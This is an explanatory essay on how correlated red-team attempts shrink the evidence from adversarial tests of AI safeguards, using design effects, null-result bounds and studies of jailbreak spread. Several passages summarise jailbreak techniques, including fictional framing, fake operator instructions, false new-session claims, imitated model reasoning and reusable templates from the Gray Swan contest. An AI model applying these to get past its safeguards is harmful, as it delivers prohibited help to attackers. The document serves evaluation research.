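# Correlated red-team attempts and the effective sample size of adversarial testing

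## What a count of red-team attempts is meant to show

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it to find out whether an attacker could get harmful help from it. Red teamers may be the developer's staff, an outside firm or volunteers competing for prizes, and other AI models now do much of the work. They target the system's safeguards, which are any measures that stop it from giving harmful help, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. An attempt that gets the prohibited help anyway is a bypass, also called a jailbreak. A test that finds no bypass has a null result. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists red-team exercises as one of several kinds of evidence a developer can offer for its safeguards, along with automated attacks and tests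 on existing datasets.

Reports of such exercises often give the number of attempts. The business magazine Raconteur, for instance, put the Institute's total at 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, which turned up more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Because attempts share testers, tools, instructions and published techniques, and each one builds on the last, thousands of them may carry no more information than a few dozen independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information about a stated question. The definition has to include the question because one exercise can have a large effective sample size for one question and a tiny one for another.

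### Attempts, sessions, testers and strategy families

An attempt is one attack on the system, scored as a success or a failure. A session is a series of attempts by one tester, who sees the result of each attempt before making the next. A strategy family is a group of attacks based on the same idea, even if their wording differs.

Suppose four testers attack a chatbot, each in five sessions of 50 attempts. All the attacks belong to three strategy families: wrapping the request in fiction, translating it into another language, and splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. If every attempt fails, the exercise can be described with equal accuracy as 1,000 failed attempts, 20 failed sessions, four failed testers or three failed families. A press release would report the 1,000 attempts, but that figure ignores clusters, which are groups of attempts that share a source, such as a tester, session,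 tool or strategy family.

### Independent trials and the bound for a null result

Two attempts are independent when the result of one has no bearing on the probability that the other succeeds. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate probabilities of failure. Take n independent attempts, each with the same success probability p. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n failures can ask how large p could be before so clean a record becomes implausible, and the usual cut-off for implausible is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

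p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n once n passes roughly 30. For 10,000 failures, the bound is 0.03%. If p were higher than that, 10,000 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and doctors have used it for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to AI safety tests. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% at the 5% level takes 299 prompts with no harmful response, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is big enough for that but far too small for rarer harms. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful response is 0.77 times as likely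 at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it is hardly evidence for either rate. Kaur states that both calculations hold only if the trials are approximately independent.

The bound also differs from a forecast, though the two are easy to confuse. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and an analyst who starts from a belief centred on that figure would, after the 167 patients, estimate the next patient's risk at 0.022%. The starting belief matters a good deal, and Winkler and colleagues show that several standard ways of expressing ignorance lead to very different answers when the event has never occurred. One of them treats every value of p as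 equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after 10,000 independent failures is about 0.01%, a third of the bound.

A count of failed attempts also depends on how failure is judged. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated evaluators over the same 1,040 model responses, and one of them labelled the responses by hand, marking 48 as successful attacks. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark missed 21 of these, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35. When such an evaluator finds no successes, there may still have been bypasses. If it catches only a share s of the real ones and misses the rest at random, the bound rises to about 3/(s × n). At the HarmBench classifier's 27 out of 48, a record of 10,000 failures would bound the true rate at 0.053% instead of 0.03%. Dependence between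 attempts can raise the bound much more. If clustering inflates the variance by a factor (the design effect) so large that 10,000 attempts carry the information of 50 independent ones, the bound is nearly 6%.

### Where independence comes from

The formula requires a population of attacks and a way of drawing from it in which no draw affects the chances of another. It does not require the attacks to look varied. Suppose a company had a complete log of the malicious requests that users sent last year and picked 500 at random. Two of the picks might be almost word for word alike, but they would still be independent draws, since near-duplicates turn up in the sample about as often as they occur in the log. Some requests might also be harder to refuse than others, but this would not matter because a random pick succeeds with the average probability for the whole log.

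Suppose one tester has a language model reword a single idea 500 times. If the safeguards block the idea, they will probably block all 500 prompts, even if the prompts have almost no phrases in common. The tester would then have learned roughly as much as from one attempt.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) make the population of harmful requests part of the definition of a test. Their threat models must include a probability distribution over these requests, along with the criteria for success and the constraints on the attacker, and the test prompts are a sample from that distribution. They observe that such probabilistic threat models are influential elsewhere in machine-learning security but largely absent from AI red teaming.

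Red teaming tends to mix two activities that software engineers have long had names for. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, Pizza and Strigini distinguish "operational" testing, which chooses cases according to their probability in actual use, from "debug" testing, in which testers look for cases they think likely to cause a failure. Most red teaming is debug testing. Testers drop unsuccessful lines of attack and pursue promising ones, which helps them find a bypass but makes their attempts a poor sample.

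A null result can be better evidence of safety when skilled people have looked for weak spots than when the same number of prompts were chosen at random. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign that would break an unsafe system nine times in ten and an acceptably safe one only one time in ten. If that campaign is run once and fails to break the system, the result carries as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would on whether a harm rate is 0.1% or half that. But the strength of this evidence comes from the team's record against systems that are in fact weak, and the number of attempts is no substitute for that record. A team that breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often provides no evidence about which kind it faced, whatever its success rate.

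### Three questions, three sample sizes

Readers use the count of attempts to answer at least three questions, each about a different population. The table gives the exact formula's results for the invented exercise of 1,000 failures, on the generous assumption that the trials in each row are independent draws from that row's population.

| Question | One trial is | Trials in the example | 95% upper bound |
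|---|---|---|---|
| Will the next attempt like these succeed? | an attempt | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Will the next attacker succeed? | a tester | 4 | 53% |
| Does an untried strategy family work? | a family | 3 | 63% |

The number of attempts comes closest to being the right sample size when the question is about the next attempt the same testers might make, with the same methods, against the same system. Even then, it is probably too high, because attempts within a session build on earlier ones.

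Attackers, by contrast, do not stop after one try, so a developer wants to know whether a person with a given level of skill, tools and patience gets through at any point. The sample for that question consists of people. Doubling the number of attempts per tester would test the safeguards harder, but the developer would still have only four testers, who are hardly a random sample. The AI Security Institute's work on this question uses effort instead of a count of attempts. The example safety case in its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* starts from an estimate of how much effort a malicious user would need to evade the safeguards. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference, for certain categories of malicious request, in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. A count of attempts would not have revealed that difference.

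Even the 63% is too optimistic for an untried strategy family. The formula assumes that the three families tested were a random sample of all families, but testers try the ones they know, and the developer has very likely heard of those too. A developer would learn little about a fourth family from further attempts within those three, however many it made. The AI Security Institute expects new methods of evading safeguards to emerge during deployment, so its safety case relies on a continuing signal of risk, such as a bounty programme for jailbreaks, as well as tests before release.

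### What published success rates count

The same confusion of units affects the attack success rate, which Wan and colleagues found in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the rate is usually the share of attack goals that the attacker met, although its name suggests the share of attacks that succeeded. A goal is a harmful request, such as help with a phishing site, and papers differ in how many tries they allow per goal.

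Their main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. One attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's generation settings. Huang and colleagues used 49 settings with eight samples each, or 392 tries per prompt, and a scoring model picked the most promising answer to be judged. The other attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and they generated only one answer per prompt. The success rate was 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. But if one try works 1% of the time, 392 independent tries yield at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, so the two percentages don't show which attack is better.

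Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 100 harmful prompts and 49 samples per prompt under each setting. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At higher temperatures, some prompts that had effectively no chance of success gained a small one. Results therefore cluster by prompt, and if a prompt never works, repeating it another 48 times after the first failure adds almost no information.

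*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of tries allowed can change a ranking of attacks. They calculate that a 1% chance of success per try becomes about 60% over 90 independent tries, though they caution that the formula may not fit adaptive attacks. On 50 requests to Vicuna, a small open-weight model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 tries per request. DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fiction, succeeded on 32% with one try per request. When each was allowed up to five tries, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

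Nguyen and colleagues' other experiment bears directly on null results. They gave Llama 2 7B each of the 50 requests once, with no jailbreak, and there were no successes under any of three evaluators. The rule for independent trials then gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate per attempt. They next sent each request 100 times, unchanged and at the same temperature. Every request now had at least one success according to an evaluator that only looks for refusal phrases. The share of requests with at least one success was 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model that followed a written scoring guide.

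The clean first run and the second run are consistent. A request that works 0.7% of the time has an even chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries, and 0.7% is well within the 5.8% bound. That bound applies to the next attempt, so an attacker who repeats the request 100 times can have a much higher chance of at least one success. How often that attacker would get anything useful is less certain, because some of the "successes" were incoherent text and picking the best of 100 answers gives an evaluator 100 chances to be wrong. In an informal check by hand, about 42% of requests produced something useful.

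## How correlation shrinks the evidence

The arithmetic for clustered data comes from survey research. An interviewer who questions ten people on one street learns less about a country than one who questions ten people in ten towns, because neighbours tend to be alike. The statistician Leslie Kish named this loss of precision the design effect in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. It is the variance of an estimate under the design used, divided by the variance from the same number of independent observations. The same arithmetic applies to red-team attempts, which are clustered by tester.

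### Deriving the design effect

Each attempt scores 1 if it bypasses the safeguards and 0 if it fails. A single score has variance p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. Suppose k testers work independently and make m attempts each, for a total of n = km. Any two attempts by the same tester have correlation ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, which runs from 0 when the outcomes are unrelated to 1 when they are always identical.

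The observed success rate is the sum of the scores divided by n. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Here there are n variances of p(1 − p). Each attempt shares its tester with m − 1 others, so n(m − 1) ordered pairs have covariance ρp(1 − p), and the remaining pairs have none. Adding these up and dividing by n² gives:

variance of the success rate = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

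The first bracket is the variance for n independent attempts, so the second is the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

If one of a tester's attempts succeeds, the probability that any other given attempt by the same tester succeeds is p + ρ(1 − p). When bypasses are rare, p is tiny and this probability is close to ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a tester who gets through once would get through on roughly one in ten of their other attempts.

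In a hypothetical exercise, 50 testers make 200 attempts each and find no bypass. If the 10,000 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 0.03%. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, which leaves an effective sample size of 478 and raises the bound to 0.63%. A correlation that many people would call weak reduces the effective sample size by 95% because each attempt is correlated with the 199 others by the same tester.

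The result depends heavily on the assumed ρ. At ρ = 0.01, the same exercise would equal about 3,340 independent attempts, with a bound of 0.09%. At ρ = 0.3, it would equal 165, with a bound of 1.8%.

The design effect, like the effective sample size, depends on what is being estimated as well as how the sample was drawn, as the UN Statistics Division notes in its guidance on household surveys. If the same 50 testers attacked two chatbots, differences in their skill would make the estimated attack success rate for each chatbot less precise, but would partly cancel out when the two rates were compared.

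### The limit of 1/ρ

The effective sample size of a single tester's m attempts is m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing top and bottom by m turns this into:

1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero, so the expression rises towards 1/ρ and never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.1 the limit is 10 attempts, and the testers in the example are already close to it, since each tester's 200 attempts count as only 9.6. If they had stopped after 20 attempts each, the exercise would have been a tenth of the size but still had an effective sample size of 345. Spreading the full 10,000 attempts over 500 testers would have given an effective sample size of about 3,450.

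Decision theorists arrived at the same limit by asking how much a decision-maker gains from consulting several experts who often make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits "remarkably low". For J experts with a common correlation ρ, the equivalent number is J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ], the same as the survey formula. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained the result geometrically and said in summary that an extra correlated expert usually adds very little.

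Measured correlations between experts can be high. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In other studies, correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. At 0.60, the formula would make the 13 forecasters worth 1.6 independent ones. That is probably too low, because Clemen and Winkler's model concerns the correlation between errors, and forecasts that are all roughly right will also agree. These figures also shouldn't be used as the ρ of a red-team exercise, since they describe numerical forecasts, not attacks that succeed or fail.

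### Testers who make different numbers of attempts

Volunteers rarely make equal numbers of attempts. If tester c makes m_c attempts, the number of ordered pairs that share a tester is the sum of m_c(m_c − 1), and the same derivation gives:

design effect = 1 + (Σm²/Σm − 1)ρ

The ratio Σm²/Σm is the average size of the cluster that a randomly picked attempt belongs to. That attempt is more likely to come from a tester who made many, so the ratio exceeds the average number of attempts per tester unless all testers made the same number.

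Kish's formula, which also allowed for unequal weights, used the plain average cluster size. He proposed it on intuitive grounds and warned that his treatment "may be incomplete and imperfect". In *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (1999), Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri derived a version from a model in which all pairs within a cluster have the same correlation. When every observation has the same weight, their measure of cluster size reduces to Σm²/Σm.

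Suppose five of the 50 testers make 1,100 attempts each and the other 45 make 100 each. The total is still 10,000 and the plain average is still 200, but Σm²/Σm is now 650. With ρ again assumed to be 0.1, the design effect is 65.9 and the effective sample size is 152. Using the plain average would give an effective sample size of 478.

Deleting the five prolific testers' attempts would raise the effective sample size from 152 to 413, even though those attempts don't destroy any information. The formula describes the precision of a simple average over attempts, and those five people have more than half the weight in that average. Giving their attempts less weight could raise the effective sample size to 462. If every attempt fails, though, every weighted average is zero, so there is no obvious reason to prefer one weighting to another. The effective sample size for the variance of an average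 may therefore be a poor guide to how much a run of failures proves.

### Hidden heterogeneity

Attempts can be correlated without influencing each other. Suppose a chatbot has an extra filter that is switched on for a random half of all days, and a tester who does not know this makes 200 attempts in one day. The filter blocks every attempt when it is on, and when it is off, each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate is 1%, and 200 independent attempts at that rate would all fail 13% of the time. Here they all fail 51% of the time, because the filter is on for half of the days.

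On any given day the attempts are independent, but someone who doesn't know which kind of day it is learns something from each result. A success proves that the filter is off and doubles the estimated chance for the next attempt. Statisticians would say that the attempts are independent given the hidden factor and dependent overall. If R is the success rate under a particular value of the hidden factor, the covariance between two attempts is the variance of R, so:

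ρ = variance of R / [p(1 − p)]

In the filter example, ρ is only about 0.01, yet a clean record is almost four times as likely as it would be if the attempts were independent. The hidden factor could equally be the tester's skill, the harmful request chosen or the strategy family.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, Kempner Institute at Harvard, 2026) uses this structure to explain how jailbreaking succeeds when an attacker samples many answers to one prompt. Let S be the probability that a single answer is safe, given the hidden factor. For a fixed value of the factor, k answers are all safe with probability S^k. Averaged over all values of the factor, that probability is E[S^k], which is never less than (E[S])^k, the result of assuming that the answers are independent.

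For large k, the average depends almost entirely on the cases where S is close to its maximum. If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, the chance of a clean record falls only as a power of k, roughly as k^(−ν), where a smaller ν means more prompts are almost perfectly safe. Doubling the number of samples then multiplies the chance by a constant factor, whereas under independence it squares the chance. If even the safest prompt has a nonzero chance of an unsafe answer, the decline eventually becomes exponential.

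Halder and colleagues found the slow decline in several small open models attacked without any added text. Adding a Greedy Coordinate Gradient string produced the faster decline in a small Llama model. A stronger GPT model stayed close to the slow decline even under attack. A long clean record against a well-defended system may therefore come mostly from prompts that were never going to work. Their experiments varied the prompt, not the tester, but the formula for E[S^k] is the same whatever the hidden factor is.

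### Why the models disagree about a null result

The beta-binomial model applies this idea to the 50 testers. Each tester has a success rate drawn from a beta distribution, and the tester's attempts are independent given that rate. The beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and two parameters, a and b, set its shape. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the correlation ρ between two attempts by one tester is 1/(a + b + 1). To keep ρ at the assumed 0.1, a + b must equal 9.

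The probability that one tester fails 200 times in a row is then a product of 200 fractions:

b/9 × (b + 1)/10 × (b + 2)/11 × … × (b + 199)/208

Raising this to the 50th power gives the probability that all 50 testers fail every time. Setting the result to 5% and solving gives a ≈ 0.019 and an average success rate of 0.21%, a third of the bound from the design effect. About 1,440 independent failures would give the same bound.

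Each tester is now worth about 29 independent attempts, even though 1/ρ is still 10. The 1/ρ limit applies to the variance of the success rate, not to a null result under this model. Further attempts by the same person still bring sharply diminishing returns. With 2,000 attempts instead of 200, each tester would have been worth about 49.

A more pessimistic assumption is that each tester succeeds either on every attempt or on none (ρ = 1). That leaves only 50 effective trials, and the bound is 5.8%.

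The shared-fate bound is so much higher because it uses a different ρ, but the beta-binomial model and the design effect use the same ρ and their bounds still differ by a factor of three. The design effect is based on variance, which measures how widely success rates are spread around their average. The probability of a null result is the average of (1 − R)^200 over testers, which depends on how many of them have success rates near zero. A tester with a success rate of one in 10,000 will fail 200 times in a row 98% of the time, while a tester with a rate of one in ten will almost never do so. Raising the second tester's rate to one in two would change the variance a great deal but barely change the chance of a null result.

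Two artificial cases, both with ρ = 0.1, show how widely the bound can vary. In one, a few testers succeed on about 10% of their attempts and all the others have no chance. A null result then shows only that the sample included none of those few, and the bound is 0.61%, almost the same as the one from the design effect. In the other, nine-tenths of the expected successes come from a low success rate that every tester shares, and the rest come from extremely rare testers who succeed every time. Here nearly every attempt gives new evidence about the shared rate, and the bound is 0.033%. Any other distribution of success rates with the same ρ gives a bound between these two, provided that attempts are independent given the tester's rate.

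| Assumption about the 50 testers | ρ | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Low rate shared by all, plus very rare testers who always succeed | 0.1 | about 9,000 | 0.033% |
| Success rates follow a beta distribution | 0.1 | about 1,440 | 0.21% |
| A few testers succeed about 10% of the time, the rest never | 0.1 | about 490 | 0.61% |
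| Design effect applied to the rule of three | 0.1 | 478 | 0.63% |
| Each tester's attempts share one fate | 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

Statisticians like the beta distribution because it makes the calculations easy, but there is no particular reason to think it is right. At the bound above, it implies that about 89% of testers have success rates below one in 10,000, and only data could show whether a real group of red teamers is like that. For a developer without such data, the design effect is useful because it falls near the cautious end of the range for a given ρ.

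One bound is the same in every row of the table. If the 50 testers are independent draws from a population, the probability that another person from that population would find at least one bypass in 200 attempts is at most 5.8%, at 95% confidence. This bound uses only the fact that none of the 50 testers found a bypass, so it doesn't depend on ρ or on a model of how success rates vary. The models differ only in how they convert that result into a success rate per attempt.

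### Why a null result cannot reveal ρ

Analysts estimate ρ by checking whether successes are concentrated in some clusters more than chance would produce. If no attempt succeeds, every tester has an observed success rate of zero, and the usual calculation can't estimate ρ because it divides zero by zero.

More failures would not help to estimate ρ. A clean record would be certain at any ρ if the true success rate were zero, and if the rate were above zero, it would be more likely under strong correlation than under weak. At a rate of 1% in the 50-tester exercise, the chance of 10,000 failures would be about 2 × 10^(−44) if the attempts were independent, about one in 2 million under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1, and about 60% if each tester's attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A developer who sees no bypasses can't cite the clean record as evidence that the attempts were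 independent, and has to get ρ from another source, such as an exercise in which some attacks worked.

### When assuming independence is optimistic

Engineers who certify safety-critical software face the same difficulty when they run a program thousands of times, see no failures, and have to decide how much confidence this justifies. They say the software "fails" when it does something wrong, so a passed test corresponds to a failed attack. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analyzed the case where an assessor is unsure whether the tests are independent.

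They used a model with two unknowns: x, the probability that the software fails a test, and λ, the probability that it fails a test immediately after failing one. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in runs, and so do passes. The probability of n passes in a row is:

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1)

This becomes (1 − x)^n when the tests are independent and 1 − x for every n when λ = 1. With λ = 1, software that fails one time in 10,000 would pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so passes after the first would add no evidence.

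Moderate correlation reduces the effective sample size far less in this model than in the 50-tester example, because each test depends directly only on the one before it. If neighbouring tests have a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 passes are equivalent to about 9,000 independent ones under the formula. The same correlation between all pairs of attempts by one tester reduced 10,000 attempts to an effective 478. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs of attempts it describes.

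Salako and Zhao combined the model with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, instead of the full prior distribution that an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs. The analyst then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the software. Salako and Zhao applied this method to a target of at most one failure per 10,000 demands, which assessors had used for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Three hypothetical assessors began with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the software met the target. Each gave a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests and another 5% to negative correlation.

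As passes accumulated, an analysis that assumed independence moved towards certainty that the software met the target. The conservative analysis gave almost the same answer at first, but its confidence then peaked and fell towards zero. This happens to any conservative assessor who gives positive correlation a probability above zero, however small. Negative correlation, in which a failure makes another less likely on the next test, made no visible difference, because a long run of passes is evidence against it.

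Passing more tests can reduce confidence because the worst-case starting point sets aside some probability for software that slightly misses the target and whose tests are perfectly correlated. Such software is almost as likely to pass a million tests as one. When tests are independent, software with a small failure rate becomes steadily less likely to pass them all as their number grows, even if it easily meets the target. Eventually, the only explanation left that fits the clean record is that the software misses the target and its tests are correlated. Salako and Zhao mention that this might happen in practice if the tests are unrepresentatively easy or the method for detecting failures is faulty. A red team has the same problem if all its attacks belong to families that the safeguards already block, or if its evaluator can't recognise a certain kind of bypass.

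The worst case is not necessarily the most likely, and the result changes if the software might be perfect. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, considered an assessor who is 70% confident that a simple protection system contains no faults. Perfect software never fails, so a long record without failures can't count against it, and confidence keeps rising as the tests continue. But it can't rise above a ceiling, because the record can't show whether the software is perfect or the tests are perfectly correlated. If the assessor assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation (an assumed figure), the ceiling is about 93%, and exceeding it requires other kinds of evidence.

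An AI developer could hardly start with 70% confidence that its safeguards are perfect. Salako and Zhao do not allow for perfection in self-driving cars, because the cars' software relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same reasoning would seem to apply to a chatbot. In one of their examples, the assessor starts with some confidence that the software's failure rate is at most one in 100,000, but none that it is zero. The software then passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor assumes the test results are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0047%. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of only 0.35%, the bound is 10%.

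They also describe when assuming independence does little harm. The bounds stay close together when the assessor has strong grounds for thinking positive correlation very unlikely, particularly if the software could be perfect. Early in testing, firmly believing in independence can even be more cautious, though this reverses as passes accumulate. They also discuss an older analysis by Chen and Mills, which used classical statistics and found that modest positive correlation changed the bounds little, while negative correlation made them smaller, so assuming independence would be pessimistic when correlation is known to be negative.

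These results apply only partly to red teaming. The method requires test cases drawn at random in proportion to how often they occur in real use, which few red teams attempt. It also treats the strength of the dependence as fixed, but a tester's attempts may become more or less alike over time. The argument about perfectly correlated tests depends on neither condition, because every attempt after the first is then a repeat.

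Finding a few failures can help the assessor. If the tests were perfectly correlated, the software would have failed all of them or none, so a mixed record rules out perfect correlation. In the self-driving example, confidence could then approach certainty in cases where an unbroken run of passes would have undermined it. But each failure found requires much more testing, and an assessor who began with too strong a suspicion of positive correlation could not recover confidence at all. Developers also tend to patch a safeguard once someone has bypassed it. Salako and Zhao note that in nuclear work, engineers who find a failure take the system offline, fix it and begin a new sequence of tests.

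## Shared public techniques

Testers who have never met can still make correlated attempts if they learned their attacks from the same places. Someone posts a jailbreak on a forum, other people copy it and change the wording, and websites collect the versions that work. Researchers then name the method and add it to a benchmark, which new testers read. Two red teams at different companies may therefore begin with much the same list of attacks, and safeguards that block those attacks will stop both teams.

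### How jailbreaks spread online

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) documents this process in detail over ChatGPT's first year. It draws on 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of these platforms had labelled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. The title comes from a famous jailbreak, usually shortened to DAN, that tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules.

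Shen and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair of jailbreaks by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5, then used an algorithm for finding groups in networks to sort the prompts into 131 "communities". About 90% of the communities contained fewer than nine prompts and averaged two accounts over 42 days. The 11 largest averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users copied and varied the prompts that worked, while the others soon disappeared.

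The method compares spelling, so a community is closer to a set of near-copies than to a family of strategies. The name DAN is among the ten most distinctive keywords of four of the 11 largest communities, so the 11 communities probably represent fewer than 11 distinct ideas.

The original DAN prompt appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. On average, a prompt community appeared on websites 23 days after its first appearance on Reddit or Discord. One community's prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because their creators had asked people to keep them off public platforms to avoid detection. A red team that got its ideas from websites would have missed these prompts for more than three months.

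For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023. Many said they found inspiration in one another's prompts, and one thought the active group on Twitter had at most a dozen people. Professional red teamers also used Twitter to build their collections of tools. One said their team had started with a framework from academic research and then had to go "back to square one".

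Inie and colleagues drew up a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques from their interviews. They stopped at 28 people because further interviews were adding little, which may partly reflect how they recruited. They started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. Such a sample overstates how closely connected the whole field was. A company that recruits red teamers by recommendation would get a similarly connected group.

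Researchers draw on the same collections of jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues took 79 prompts from a website called JailbreakChat, and Inie and colleagues cite another study that sorted 78 prompts from the same site into ten patterns. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses the site's records of user votes to simulate how jailbreaks rise and fall in popularity. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns published attack papers into runnable code and tests all the attacks under the same conditions. This makes the attacks easier to compare, but testers who rely on such a library will all start with the same attacks.

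The two 2023 papers cover a period that has ended. JailbreakChat stopped updating in May 2023, and the original DAN community stopped spreading after October of that year. A much larger set of attacks from 2025 included some newer techniques but still contained many near-copies.

### The 2025 Gray Swan competition

The 1.8 million attempts that Raconteur reported came from a public competition held in March and April 2025. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, organised it with sponsorship from the AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked AI agents, which can use tools such as databases as well as chat, and tried to make them break their own rules. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the competition had 44 target behaviours, such as revealing another patient's medical records.

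The organisers looked for attacks that worked on many behaviours with little change. They converted every successful single-message attack into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For each attack, they retrieved the 100 most similar others and linked it to those that had a similarity above 0.9 and targeted a different behaviour. Attacks joined by a chain of links formed a cluster. The organisers plotted the clusters that covered at least five behaviours and two models and had an average internal similarity above 0.9.

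Each of these clusters is more or less a single template with a blank for the harmful request. One template worked on 58% of the behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% with each of Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. If the organisers tried it on all 44 behaviours, this template alone produced nearly 100 successes. The prize rules may have encouraged such reuse, since they rewarded the total number of successes as well as speed and being first.

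These clusters can't be used to calculate an effective sample size for the competition. The organisers say that most attacks were tailored to a particular behaviour and model, and they set their thresholds to pick out the exceptions. They also clustered only the successful attempts, and about 97% of attempts failed. Many of the failures may have been copies of a few popular templates, so a tester would need to cluster the failures too before deciding how much evidence they provide.

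A second analysis came closer to grouping attacks by strategy family. The organisers used a different model to embed whole successful conversations, and for one behaviour they found clusters that roughly matched the attackers' strategies. Attackers very commonly disguised a message as new instructions from the system's operator, and variants of this strategy succeeded against every model and every behaviour. Other attackers falsely claimed that a new session had begun or inserted text that imitated the model's own reasoning. The false instructions resemble prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023, which told ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions. Imitating the model's reasoning is probably a newer technique, because it copies the separate reasoning text that recent models write before answering.

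### One attack on several models

A red team that runs the same 100 attacks on each of five models gets 500 results, in 100 clusters of five. If an attack fails on four of the models because they have all learned to recognise it, it will probably fail on the fifth. If the correlation between results for the same attack is assumed to be 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the effective sample size for the average success rate is 500 / 4.2, or about 119. With an assumed correlation of 0.4, it is about 192.

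Testing more models also adds little evidence about any one of them. Repeating an attack on a second model with the same weaknesses mostly confirms the first result, while a result from a model with different weaknesses is poor evidence about the first model.

The competition data suggest that models share many weaknesses. When the organisers tried attacks that had succeeded on one model against the others, those that had beaten the more robust models tended to work widely. Models from the same developer were vulnerable to similar attacks. The organisers also built a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks, with up to five for each combination of behaviour and model, and ran it on 19 models. Most broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts, including two models that had not been in the competition.

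In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) examined why attacks transfer between models. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. The more than two million answers therefore come from only 33 strategies.

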